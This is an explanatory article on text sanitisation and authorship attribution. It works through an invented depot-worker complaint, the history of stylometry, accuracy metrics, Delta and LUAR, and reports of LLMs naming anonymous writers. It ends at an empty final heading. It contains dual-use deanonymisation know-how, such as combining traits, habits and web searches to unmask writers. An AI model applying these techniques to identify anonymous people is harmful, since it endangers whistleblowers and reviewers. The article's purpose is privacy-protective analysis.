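# Text sanitisation and authorship attribution by large language models

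## What sanitisation removes and what an attacker needs

Text sanitisation means changing a text before release so that readers cannot tie it to a person. It ranges from deleting names to having a machine rewrite the whole text. Authorship attribution means working out who wrote a text, and stylometry is the long-established branch of it that relies on measurable habits of style. Deanonymisation is broader and means using any kind of evidence to link an anonymous or pseudonymous text to a real person or to another account.

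A writer can use a large language model to reword a text to hide who wrote it, and an attacker can use one to identify the author. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, and the model received them one at a time, with no web access and no list of names. It named the right reviewer for 55% of them.

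An attacker can identify a text's author through two channels. The content channel is what the text says, including the events, places, opinions and expertise it mentions or reveals. The style channel is how the text says it, including details such as punctuation and the choice between "since" and "because". Most kinds of sanitisation restrict one channel more than the other.

### One complaint in five steps

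Take an invented complaint that a worker means to post on a site for reviewing employers:

> I have worked nights at the Harrow Lane depot of Brantley Freight since March 2019. On 14 May Colin Meades told Priya and me to sign off the brake checks on two refrigerated trailers before we had done them – we refused – and neither of us has had a Sunday shift since. Dawn in HR says she is definately looking into it. Mind you, she said that about the forklift.

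Deleting names changes "Colin Meades told Priya and me" to "a manager told a colleague and me", and also removes the names of the depot, the firm and Dawn. A stranger can no longer search for any of these names. The text still contains the two dates, the night shift, the brake checks and the refrigerated trailers, and anyone with the staff rota for 14 May can use those details to identify the writer.

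**Details generalised.** The dates and particulars now go as well:

> I have worked nights at a depot for several years. In the spring a manager told a colleague and me to sign off safety checks on some vehicles before we had done them – we refused – and neither of us has had a weekend shift since. HR says it is definately looking into it. Mind you, it said that about something else.

The rota is much less useful against this version. Deleting names and generalising details are both identifier removal, which leaves the rest of the wording unchanged. The misspelling, the spaced dashes and the dry "Mind you" are all still there.

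A spelling and grammar checker changes "definately" to "definitely" and may split the sentence at the dashes. The misspelling and the dashes were idiosyncratic markers, meaning habits that the situation did not require of the writer. The checker keeps "Mind you" because it is not an error. It also keeps the short, blunt clauses, the order of the story and the proportions of small words like "that" and "it".

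**Whole text paraphrased by a model.** The result might read:

> I am a long-standing night worker at a depot and would like to report a concern. Earlier this year, a manager told a colleague and me to approve vehicle safety checks before completing them. We declined, and neither of us has received weekend work since. HR has told me it is investigating, but it said the same about an earlier matter.

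The sanitised text keeps almost none of the writer's phrasing, but it keeps every claim, the order of the claims, and the writer's choice to end on HR's earlier promise. Machine rewording can also leave odd details unchanged. In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, Wang, Juola and Riddell (2022) machine-translated essays into German and back, and one writer's misspelling, "optomistic", remained.

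A one-sentence summary replaces the complaint: "A depot worker reports that two employees lost weekend shifts after refusing to approve vehicle safety checks in advance." This removes the writer's sentences, their order and the aside about HR, but keeps the accusation, because without it there would be nothing to publish. A stranger can do little with the summary, but the manager who gave the order remembers the two people who refused.

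So the same summary can be safe against one reader and nearly useless against another.

### Four questions about authorship

Suppose the depot has 40 people on its night rota and the manager is sure that one of them wrote the complaint. Picking that person from the list is closed-set attribution, which Wang (2023) describes as the standard form of the problem in the survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*. A program learns from samples of each candidate's writing and then assigns the unsigned text to one of them. It always produces a name, even if an agency driver who was never on the rota wrote the complaint. Some systems can therefore answer "none of these" or give no answer.

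In open-world attribution, the attacker has no list of candidate authors, so the author could be anyone. Desai and colleagues used this setting when they asked a model to name reviewers.

Verification means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. An attacker with a list of candidates can do this for each one, comparing the complaint with that person's emails, and may find that none match. Wang recommends verification when the attacker knows only some of the possible authors.

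Linkage applies the same question to two accounts, neither of which needs to carry a real name. *Are 140 Characters Enough?* (2014), a study of Twitter, starts from the observation that many people keep several accounts to separate parts of their lives. If the depot worker complains under one pseudonym and talks about football under another, linkage connects the two accounts, so a home town mentioned on the football account can be tied to the complaint. A real name found through either account then identifies the person behind both.

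### From the Federalist papers to 100,000 bloggers

Modern stylometry dates from the early 1960s, when the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the Federalist papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. The authorship of twelve was disputed between Hamilton and Madison. Sentence length could not separate the two men, who averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words, and the rate of a word like "war" depended on the topic. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, instead used function words, the small grammatical words that every subject needs. Hamilton wrote "upon" about three times in a thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. For each of 30 words, they calculated how probable the count in a disputed paper was at Hamilton's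 rate and at Madison's, took the ratio, and multiplied the ratios together. For example, suppose a 2,000-word essay contains no "upon". At Hamilton's rate the expected count is six, and under the Poisson distribution, the simplest model of word counts, the probability of none is e⁻⁶, or 0.25%. At Madison's rate the expected count is a third, and the probability of none is about 72%, so the absence of "upon" favours Madison by nearly 290 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace put more trust in a model that lets a writer's rate vary from essay to essay, which reduces such odds. They attributed all twelve papers to Madison, the weakest at odds of 80 to 1, and published the full study as a book, *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964).

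For decades afterwards almost nobody tried the method on more than a few hundred authors. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, tried it on 100,000 bloggers. They typically took three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, turned each into about 1,200 numbers that had little to do with its topic, and ranked every blog by how well it matched. The right blog came first 20% of the time. In the same year Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, studied writers who try to avoid being identified. Forty-five people recruited online each provided about 6,500 words of their formal prose, then wrote one passage while trying to hide their style and another imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy. They were amateurs and the whole task took them about an hour, yet accuracy on the disguised passages fell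 to roughly chance. Their success encouraged work on authorship obfuscation software, which rewrites a text to hide its author while keeping its meaning.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Narayanan and colleagues matched text to the correct blog among 100,000 candidates 20% of the time. A random guess would be right 0.001% of the time, so their result was 20,000 times better than chance. With N equally likely candidates the chance level is 1/N, and attribution accuracy can only be interpreted by comparison with it.

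*Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested language models by giving them a text and a list of anonymous author labels, with no samples of anyone's writing. When the list grew from 10 authors to 15, the accuracy of one model, Qwen, rose from 6.0% to 7.3%, although it had learned nothing about any of the authors. With ten texts per author, 7.3% is 11 correct answers out of 150, and guessing would get 10 on average.

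| Test | Candidates | Correct | Chance | Correct ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, labels only (*Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*) | 10 | 6.0% | 10% | 0.6 |
| Qwen, labels only (same test) | 15 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 1.1 |
| New essays, no disguise (Wang and colleagues) | 10 | about 40% | 10% | 4 |
| New essays, deliberate disguise (Wang and colleagues) | 10 | about 20% | 10% | 2 |
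| Blog posts (Narayanan and colleagues) | 100,000 | 20% | 0.001% | 20,000 |

The two middle rows come from a repeat of the disguise experiment, and they show that defences must also be tested against a fair baseline. Brennan and colleagues had compared the disguised passages with the same people's older writing, where a program can use a writer's recurring subjects as clues. Wang and colleagues added a control group, who wrote on the set topic without being asked to hide anything. The program was much less accurate on those essays than on the older samples, and disguise halved that lower accuracy, to twice the level of guessing. Disguise therefore does help, but part of the drop that Brennan and colleagues found probably came from the change of subject. Each group had only 17 to 27 writers, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

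Top-k accuracy counts a success whenever the true author is among the first k guesses. For the bloggers, top-20 accuracy was 35%. This is often the more realistic measure of danger, because an investigator can check 20 people by other means. In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), his account of the blog study, Narayanan suggests using location, or login times obtained from the blog host, to identify the author among them. Top-k accuracy still has to be judged against the number of candidates, since 20 names picked at random from a rota of 40 would include the author half the time.

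All of these scores assume that the attacker has to answer every time. A careful attacker answers only when confident. Precision is the share of the names given that are right. Recall is the share of all the authors whom the attacker correctly names. Narayanan and colleagues raised precision from 20% to over 80% this way, while recall fell from 20% to 10%. Across 100,000 bloggers, the careful attacker would name about 12,500 and get 10,000 right. Such an attacker is much more dangerous than one who names all 100,000 and gets 80,000 wrong, even though the careful attacker correctly identifies fewer people.

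Researchers often fix the precision and report the recall that goes with it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) linked accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles after removing direct identifiers. At 99% precision, meaning about one in a hundred of the matches it made was wrong, their system correctly identified 45.1% of the people (its recall). An older method without language models identified 0.1% at the same precision.

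That figure also assumes, as Lermen and colleagues state, that everyone they searched for was in the pool. An attacker might correctly link 45 of every 100 accounts whose owner is in the pool, and wrongly name someone for one in every 200 accounts whose owner is not. If only 100 of 10,000 accounts had an owner in the pool, the attacker would get 45 correct names and about 50 false ones, so precision would fall below half even though the software had not changed.

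### What the attacker holds

**Writing samples.** An employer already has samples of its employees' writing in their stored emails and reports. Wang tests what an employer could do with them, using a real dispute. Someone posted a harsh anonymous review of the games company Machine Zone on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, and the company sued to find out who. A trial court ordered Glassdoor to help, but an appeal court reversed the order. Machine Zone never tried stylometry, so Wang simulated the attempt with about 6,500 words from each of 17 volunteers, holding back one sample to stand in for the anonymous review. A simple program that counted function words ranked the true author first, with a probability of 0.18 against 0.06 by chance. After the sample was translated into German and back, the same author ranked third. Wang counts that as a successful defence, and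 it is if the employer acts only on the top name, but an employer who calls in the top three suspects would still reach the right person.

According to Wang, older methods need several thousand words from each candidate and several hundred in the unsigned document, written in a similar register (the way of writing that the situation calls for) and not heavily edited. The depot complaint is only about seventy words long. The employer's samples are also in a different register, because they are work emails rather than angry reviews. When Narayanan and colleagues tried to match one blog to a different blog by the same person, accuracy fell from 20% to about 12%.

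A public list of committee members or staff, though harmless by itself, can help an attacker considerably, even if the attacker has only the names. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers, and its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. An attacker choosing only from that list could not have scored above 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off it.

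An attacker without a list of candidate authors can build one by searching the web. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a program that searches for likely authors of an article, collects other articles by each, and compares them with the target one by one, using both measures such as average word length and a language model's assessment. The program that Lermen and colleagues built for the open web relies mainly on content. It takes a summary of what an account has revealed about its owner and searches for a person who fits. Each attempt cost them between one and four dollars. They point out that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues. Most people were protected because nobody would pay an investigator to spend hours on them, and that protection has largely gone.

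An attacker can paste the text into a model and ask who wrote it, relying only on what the model absorbed in training. This attack takes the least effort, but it works only on people whose writing was in the training data. The danger is serious for an established novelist or a prolific forum user. A depot worker who has never published anything faces little risk from it, and much more from an employer who can compare the text with six years of their emails.

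### Traits are not names

Researchers use the term profiling for inferring a writer's traits, such as that they are about fifty, grew up in Leeds and speak Polish at home, rather than naming them. Profiling can succeed where attribution fails, because a text may reveal traits of a writer whom no model has encountered. Revealing those traits can itself embarrass or endanger the writer, but profiling affects anonymity mainly by shrinking the list of candidates. A few traits together can narrow that list to one person. Wang cites an estimate that sex, date of birth and postcode together single out 63% of the US population, and Lermen and colleagues cite an older estimate of 87%.

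Bits of information put traits and style on one scale. One bit is whatever cuts the pool of candidates in half. The blogger dynomight counts about 490 million people living in the English-speaking countries, so singling out one of them takes about 29 bits. Narayanan reckons that a writer's preference between two near-synonyms such as "since" and "because" yields less than one, which is why stylometry has to pile up hundreds of small habits. (Clues add up in this way only if they are independent. Learning that someone drives lorries and then that they hold a lorry licence is hardly two discoveries.)

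Identifying the writer among the 40 people on the depot's rota takes 5.3 bits of information. If ten of them are over fifty, a reader who can tell that the writer is over fifty has two of those bits. The one-sentence summary keeps none of the writer's style, but the manager can still learn from it that the complaint concerns the two people who refused to sign. If one of those two wrote it, the manager needs only one more bit to identify the writer.

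## Why a writer's habits can outlast a rewrite

A habit survives a rewrite when the task gives no reason to change it. The grammar checker left "Mind you" in the depot worker's complaint, and the paraphrasing model cut the phrase but kept the order of the story. Whether a surviving habit helps an attacker identify the writer depends on how many other people share it.

### What belongs to the situation and what to the writer

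In the linguistics textbook *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad distinguish three things that people commonly group together as "style". A register is the language suited to a situation, and its features are common because they serve a purpose there. People in conversation say "I" and "you" and ask questions because they are addressing each other, while a news reporter has little reason to do so. Genre concerns the conventions for structuring a complete text, such as how a letter opens and closes, and a genre feature may occur only once. Style, in their narrower sense, covers preferences that are associated with a particular author or period and don't serve a purpose in the situation.

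The complaint uses "I" and the past tense because somebody reporting a grievance has to say what happened to them. "Mind you" and the spaced dashes are the writer's own habits.

To find what is individual in a person's language, the linguist David Crystal, in *Style*, first sets aside the traces of region, class and period, which people seldom vary, and then the habits that go with an occupation or a level of formality, which everyone in the same position shares. Crystal and his co-author Derek Davy describe what remains as "the occasional linguistic idiosyncrasies which characterize an individual's uniqueness". *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, by Baumler, Bao and colleagues, adopts this definition in its study of machine-drafted personal writing. An attacker trying to identify a writer has no reason to ignore the features Crystal sets aside, because a regional word, such as a Liverpool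 word for "hospital", also narrows the list of possible authors.

Crystal adds that nobody can recognise an idiosyncrasy without knowing what is normal. He doubts that anyone can settle whether one man wrote all the Pauline epistles, because so few other letters survive from the period. Similarly, an employer who finds spaced dashes in both the complaint and one driver's emails cannot tell whether the habit is unusual until they check how many other drivers share it.

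Register narrows the possible writers to a group. A text that recommends rejection and asks for another baseline probably comes from someone who reviews machine-learning papers, but thousands of people could have written it. An attacker who already has the list of reviewers learns nothing more from the register, since everyone on the list writes that way, and can tell them apart only by habits that vary from one reviewer to another.

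The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023, revised September 2026) describes a study of six White House press secretaries whose language remained recognisably their own for at least a year or two, even though they held the same job and used the same register. Separating personal habits from the register takes work. A researcher looking for Tony Blair's own turns of phrase in three million words had to filter out most of the candidates because they belonged to the register.

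The linguist Jack Grieve accepts that stylometry works but disputes what it measures. He compared two columnists on the same newspaper. One told stories about people and past events, and the other explained things in long noun phrases. Counting function words distinguished them, and so did a grammatical analysis, which showed this difference in approach. Grieve argues that each columnist was writing in a slightly different register. Wang leaves open whether he is right. If he is, a writer's habits may not carry over to a different kind of text, which would help a depot worker whose employer has only work emails to compare.

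### Small words, letter sequences, punctuation and spelling

Function words are good evidence of authorship partly because writers seldom choose them deliberately. In an experiment that Wang reports, eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts on set topics. Using the counts of 60 function words, a program identified which of two students had written a text 81.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 50 function words and eight punctuation marks, it reached 88.1%. The method also works on ordinary internet posts. Wang's earlier survey of defences describes a 2000 study in which Rao and Rohatgi split each of 68 users' posts into two halves and compared the frequencies of common words. For 40 of the users, the two halves matched each other better than they matched anyone else's posts.

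Character sequences are runs of letters, spaces or punctuation marks, usually two to five characters long. A program that counts them captures function words, word endings, spelling and punctuation together, without any knowledge of grammar. "Definately" contains the three-letter sequences "ina", "nat" and "ate" where "definitely" has "ini", "nit" and "ite", so the misspelling changes the counts even if the program has no rule for detecting it. The method's weakness is that the counts also depend on the subject. If someone's known writing is all about theatre, it will have an unusually high count of "th", and a program may then wrongly attribute a stranger's essay on theory to them.

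Punctuation can identify an author even when the words are removed. In *Pull out all the stops*, Darmon, Bazzi and colleagues (2019) took 14,947 books by 651 authors from Project Gutenberg and deleted everything except ten kinds of punctuation mark and the number of words between them. A neural network trained on 80% of the books named the right author for 72% of the rest, compared with 0.24% for guessing in proportion to each author's output. Accuracy was 36% using only the frequency of each mark and 62% using how often each mark followed each other mark, so much of the information lies in the sequence.

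That result comes from whole books, each with thousands of punctuation marks. The depot complaint has seven, and the two most distinctive are dashes, which Darmon and colleagues excluded because the library's files do not record them consistently. They also could not separate an author's punctuation from an editor's. The same features sorted books into 32 genres with about 65% accuracy, so some of the success in identifying authors may come from the genre each one wrote in.

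Spelling mistakes and other oddities can be the most distinctive evidence when they occur. Wang reports one experiment in which adding error features to a program raised its accuracy from 61.7% to about 70%, though the researchers warned that a short text may contain none of a writer's usual errors. Correct spelling can also be a clue. The flawless spelling in the manifesto of the Unabomber, an American terrorist, pointed to his education. Some oddities persist when a writer changes subject. In a study of Reddit users who used emoji, emoji habits were about as informative in a new forum as in the old one, while the accuracy of a standard set of features fell by 26.6 percentage points.

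### When the topic or the genre changes

An attacker rarely has samples on the same subject as the anonymous text, so the habits that matter most are those that do not depend on subject. Mikros and Argiri, whose work Wang describes, studied two Greek journalists who each wrote about culture and politics. Even the journalists' use of function words varied with subject, significantly so for four of the ten words examined. The researchers then kept only 22 measures that did not vary with subject. A program using these could no longer tell culture from politics (49% accuracy), but it still told the two writers apart 93% of the time, down from 96%. Telling only two writers apart is an easy test, but the result shows that a large part of a writer's signal can be independent of subject.

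Which features work best also depends on whether the subject changes. Sapkota and colleagues sorted three-character sequences into types. When known and unknown articles came from the same domain, sequences from the middle of words gave 61.0% accuracy, while sequences with a punctuation mark in the middle gave 12.4%, the worst of any type. When the domain changed, in a collection of *Guardian* columns, the same punctuation sequences were the best type, at 46.1%. Sequences from the middle of words probably did well in the first test because they reflected the articles' subject.

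A change of genre makes attribution harder than a change of topic does. Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues had 21 students write on six topics in each of six genres. A program identified the student 94% of the time when trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, and 82% of the time when trained on five genres and tested on the sixth. Guessing would give about 5%. Both results are high, but they come from a small group of people writing on assignment. For nine authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese, programs trained on the classical texts did little better than chance on the vernacular ones. In the broadest recent benchmark that Wang covers, with ten languages and 66 genres, the best of 50 models had the right author among its top five guesses 25.8% of the time.

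Texts by the same writer also become harder to match as the time between them grows. For six nineteenth-century French novelists, a program's average confidence that two works shared an author fell from 0.95 for works published within a year of each other to 0.81 for those published fifteen years apart. An employer's recent emails are therefore better evidence than old ones.

### Burrows's Delta

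John Burrows published the most widely used measure of stylistic distance in 2002. His Delta compares how far two texts depart from the average on each of the most common words. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) gives 50 to 500 as the usual number of words. For each word, the analyst takes its frequency in a text, subtracts the average frequency across the collection, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much texts usually differ. The result is a z-score. Delta is the average gap between the two texts' z-scores, ignoring signs:

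Δ(Q, A) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(Q) − zᵢ(A)|

Here Q is the questioned text, A is a candidate's known writing and n is the number of words compared. The candidate with the smallest Delta is the most likely author.

The table works through an invented case with three words and three candidates. Each cell shows occurrences per thousand words, followed by the z-score.

| Word | Average (standard deviation) | Questioned text | Ann | Ben | Cat |
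|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 (10) | 52, −0.8 | 50, −1.0 | 65, +0.5 | 56, −0.4 |
| that | 12 (3) | 15, +1.0 | 16.5, +1.5 | 12, 0 | 13.5, +0.5 |
| but | 5 (1) | 6.5, +1.5 | 6, +1.0 | 4, −1.0 | 5.75, +0.75 |
| Delta | | | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.55 |

For Ann the gaps are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.40, so Delta attributes the questioned text to Ann. In raw counts, "the" would account for 70% of the distance between Ben and the questioned text because it is so common. After standardising, most of that distance comes from "but", the rarest of the three words.

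Cat departs from the average in the same directions and proportions as the questioned text, but half as far. A later version of Delta measures the angle between the two sets of z-scores instead of the gaps. Its score is the cosine of that angle, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. Cat scores 1.00 and Ann 0.93, so this version picks Cat. Wang summarises tests on novels in three languages in which ignoring the size of the departures was the decisive improvement, and the pattern of a writer's preferences identified the writer better than the strength of those preferences.

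Analysts still have to keep the texts' subject matter from affecting the comparison. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) removes pronouns, as well as words that occur in too few of the texts, before calculating Delta. Eder found that such methods needed samples of about 5,000 words for English novels, and that more than 60% of attributions were wrong with samples of 1,000 words.

Given enough text, an author's stylistic signal can survive the replacement of every word. When researchers apply Delta to translated novels, it usually groups the books by original author rather than by translator. A translator keeps the scenes, the amount of dialogue and often the sentence breaks, and these may determine how often many small words appear in the new language. This explanation is a hypothesis, and some of the match may come from the subject matter.

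### How LUAR learns from pairs of texts

LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations) dates from 2021 and needs no list of words chosen in advance. A language model turns each of several excerpts of a person's writing into a list of numbers, and LUAR combines these into a single list, or vector, that represents the whole sample. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) describes the combining step, which keeps the largest value at each position, so a strong feature in one excerpt can count even if the others lack it. Researchers such as Baumler and colleagues compare two samples by taking the cosine between their vectors, as in the later version of Delta.

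Training determines what the numbers mean. The system sees two samples by one author alongside samples by others, and the training adjusts it so that the matching pair ends up close together and the rest further apart. In a typical form of this contrastive training, the score is the probability of picking the right partner:

P(right partner) = exp(s⁺/τ) / [exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)]

Here s⁺ is the similarity to the author's other sample, each s⁻ is the similarity to a stranger's sample, and τ sets how sharply the score responds to differences. Suppose τ is 0.1, the author's other sample has a similarity of 0.6, and two strangers' samples have 0.5 and 0.2. The probability is 72%. If training lowers the 0.5 to 0.3, the probability rises to 94%. Over many authors, such adjustments favour features that stay constant for one person and differ between people.

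Nothing in the training requires these features to be stylistic. If someone always writes about vintage cars, that topic is constant in their writing and rare in other people's. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) explains that training on a diverse set of authors should favour style over topic, but that separating the two completely may not be possible.

Tests give conflicting results on how much topic remains in models' representations of authors. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) measured how far apart a version of LUAR placed different authors. Those distances followed differences in topic fairly closely and differences in style more closely. In a harder test, a model must choose between a text in the same style on a different subject and a text on the same subject in a different style.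 Wang reports that a model trained much like LUAR chose the matching style only 24% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Another version reached 42% after training that compared different authors within the same conversation, so that topic could not separate them. LUAR itself ranked first in a recent benchmark for finding an author's other texts, but scored very low for independence from content.

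LUAR's accuracy also depends on its training data. In *Layered Insights* (2025), a version trained on Amazon reviews ranked the correct author of other Amazon reviews in its top eight 83% of the time. On the same reviews, the figure was 72% for a version trained on Reddit and 37% for one trained on fan fiction.

LUAR similarity may therefore fall after a rewrite because the rewrite changed the style, removed some of the content, or both. It may be high just because both texts are about the same topic, such as brake checks.

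### Three habits among 3,342 reviewers

Singling out one person in the English-speaking countries takes about 29 bits of information. If an anonymous review was written by one of a conference's 3,342 reviewers, knowing which conference it was for supplies about 17 of those bits, and identifying the reviewer takes the other 11.7.

Suppose the review shows three habits, with invented frequencies. Five per cent of reviewers use spaced dashes, 20% save their main objection for last, and 3% write "definately". A habit shared by a fraction p of the group is worth log₂(1/p) bits, so these are worth 4.3, 2.3 and 5.1 bits, or 11.7 in total. If the habits are independent, the number of reviewers who would match all three by chance is

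3,342 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.03 ≈ 1.

The attacker can expect to find the writer and, on average, one innocent person. Sometimes there will be no innocent match and sometimes two or three. An attacker who chose at random among the matches would be right about 63% of the time.

Now a paraphrasing tool removes the dashes and the misspelling. The main objection still comes last, which narrows the candidates to about 668 reviewers, too many for the attacker to identify the writer. But the review also shows that its writer works on a topic that only 1% of the reviewers study. This provides another 6.6 bits of information and leaves about seven people, few enough to check one by one.

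The multiplication fails when habits are correlated. Perhaps people who switch off their grammar checker are more likely both to use spaced dashes and to write "definately", so that half of the reviewers who make the misspelling also use the dashes. Then 1.5% of reviewers have both habits, instead of the 0.15% expected if the habits were independent, and about ten people match all three habits where the attacker expected one. The attacker has counted 3.3 bits twice and will be far too confident in accusing anyone.

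Habits can overlap with topic in the same way. If everyone in the small field saves the main objection for last, the habit is part of the field's register and adds nothing once the topic is known, so 33 people remain instead of seven. The opposite error occurs with two habits that seldom appear together, such as American spelling and a British idiom, which identify a writer better than their separate frequencies suggest. Multiplying by the share of people with the first habit who also have the second avoids both errors, but estimating that share takes many more writing samples.

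### What no faithful rewriter can remove

The limits of any rewriting tool follow from a general argument. Let A be the author, X the original text, Y the rewritten text and M the meaning that readers must be able to recover. The information that the original text gives about its author, I(A; X), is the average number of bits by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about who wrote it.

If the rewriter sees only the original text, anything the new version reveals about the author must have come through the original. The new version therefore cannot contain more information about the author than the old one, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If readers can recover the meaning from the new version, it must also contain at least as much information about the author as the meaning does. Together:

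I(A; M) ≤ I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; X)

In the conference example, the topic is part of the meaning and gives an attacker 6.6 bits of information about who the author is. A rewrite that keeps the topic therefore leaves an able attacker with at most about 33 candidates on average, however thoroughly it changes the wording. Leaving more candidates requires cutting content or making it vaguer, as the one-sentence summary of the depot complaint did.

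The upper limit assumes that every clue to the writer's identity comes from the original text. A writing assistant that remembers a user's earlier messages may add a detail from them. The decision to use a rewriting tool can also be a clue, if only two people on the night rota would think of it. The limit also assumes an attacker who makes the best possible use of everything in the text. A weaker attacker may do better with the rewritten version, for example if the tool spelled out an abbreviation that the attacker had not understood.

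### Habits above the level of the sentence

A paraphrase works through the text one sentence at a time, so it leaves in place much of what it could remove. The table lists habits that might survive for this reason, with the state of the evidence for each.

| Habit | In the depot complaint | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Order of argument | Incident, refusal, lost shifts, HR | Hypothesis |
| Links between sentences | "Dawn" becomes "she", who is then the subject of the aside | Measured in unedited books; survival is a hypothesis |
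| Paragraphs and layout | A single block with no greeting | Measured in unedited emails and posts; survival is a hypothesis |
| Space given to each point | Two of the four sentences concern HR | Hypothesis |
| Choice of examples | The forklift | Hypothesis |
| What the writer notices | It was the Sunday shifts that stopped | Hypothesis |

Wang reviews studies that measured these habits. Feng and Hirst tracked how people and things recur from one sentence to the next in 19 books by nine authors, and found that these patterns were often as useful as standard features and sometimes more useful. In another experiment, such features began to help only in texts of about 600 to 1,000 words, so they are unlikely to matter in a short complaint. Layout added between 4 and 14 percentage points in one set of tests with five authors, and almost nothing in another with three.

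The closest evidence on whether habits survive a rewrite comes from machine-written texts. Kikteva and colleagues reduced essays by language models to diagrams of their claims and reasons, then used the diagrams to identify which model had written each essay. When the essays had been paraphrased, or translated into another language and back, this method beat methods based on wording by up to 27 points. On unaltered essays it scored lower, with 66% to 81% against 90% for the wording-based methods. Whether human writers have equally stable habits of reasoning remains untested.

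A writer's choice of examples and the things they notice are partly matters of content. The forklift is a fact about the depot, but a tendency to end on an old grievance could also appear in the same person's complaints about a landlord or a bank. A rewriter can move the forklift to another sentence without changing the meaning, but cannot remove it and still report everything the writer said.

### Necessary, sufficient, both or neither

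Removing style is necessary to hide who wrote a text if an attacker can still identify authors whenever their style remains. Whether it is sufficient is a separate question, which depends on whether the attacker can identify authors from the remaining content.

To test whether hiding an author requires changing their style, researchers have to keep the wording and make the content useless as a clue. They might have many people describe the same events, then give the attacker samples of each person's writing on other subjects. If attribution still beats chance, the style has to be changed, at least against that attacker. Deleting names from ordinary texts does not isolate style, because the attacker may use the job, dates or opinions that remain. Parallel translations of the Bible come closer, since every version has the same content. Wang reports that a program trained on data where content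 could not help chose correctly between two versions 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Style alone can therefore identify a text's source, though choosing between two well-documented translations is much easier than finding one reviewer among thousands.

To test whether removing style is enough to prevent attribution, researchers need texts that keep their content but none of their original style. They first confirm that the style has gone by checking that an attacker using style alone does no better than chance, even after training on rewritten texts. They then give the rewritten text to an attacker that can also use content. If this attacker still beats chance, removing style was not enough, and even a large drop in accuracy, say from 55% to 20% among thousands of candidates, shows only that rewriting helps. If accuracy falls to chance, removing style was enough against the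 attackers they tried, though a stronger one might still succeed. In one collection of news stories, where each journalist covers a fixed beat, heavy rewriting made no significant difference to attribution, and the researchers concluded that the topic was identifying the journalists.

Whether removing style is necessary or sufficient to hide the writer's identity can depend on the text. If style and content would each identify the writer on their own, removing style is necessary but not sufficient, because the content has to be changed too. If the attacker needs both to identify the writer, removing either is enough, so the writer could keep every dash and misspelling and generalise the details instead.

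## Reports from writers who tested models on their own text

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, and asked who had written them. The passage was about a Ukrainian television comedy, and the model answered "Kelsey Piper". She had turned off its memory and was using a private mode, and she got the same answer through the API and on a friend's computer. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper (2026) admits that a political column by someone with so much published work is an easy case, so she also tested other kinds of writing and other companies' models.

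| Text | Words | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a column | 125 | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | about 145 | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | about 300 | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel | about 500 | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | about 230 | Piper | Piper | not reported |

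The trials across registers are better evidence than the column that a model is using the writer's habits. In a column, the subject, register and habits all point to the same person, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model used. If the subject and register change and the answer stays the same, habits become the likelier explanation. ChatGPT's wrong answers illustrate guessing by subject. It named a political blogger for the column, an education blogger for the school report, and a fantasy novelist for the novel.

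Some of Piper's passages contained clues in their content. The progress report refers to itself as a "blog post", and she has written about education. The application essay is about competitive debating, and Piper concedes that the model may have reasoned from that. The film review and the novel are better evidence of a stylistic fingerprint, though the model needed four times as many words to identify her from the novel as from the column. Both results count against Grieve's suspicion that habits belong to a register, at least for one very prolific writer.

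### The reasons the models gave

Piper found many of the models' explanations absurd even when the name was right. Claude's explanation for the film review was that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, famously love the film. Piper doubts that they do. According to ChatGPT, the application essay was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy. She thinks the models pick up on tics they cannot describe and invent the reasoning afterwards.

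If she is right, asking a model for its reasons cannot show whether it identified a writer by style or topic. The sociologist Mark Carrigan, in *Ask an LLM*, gave a page of an unpublished draft to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the first clue it listed was a citation of the social theorist Margaret Archer. That clue is part of the content, and an editor could delete it. But only a second trial with the citation removed would show whether the model would still reach the same answer.

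### A eulogy, a romance novel and some old essays

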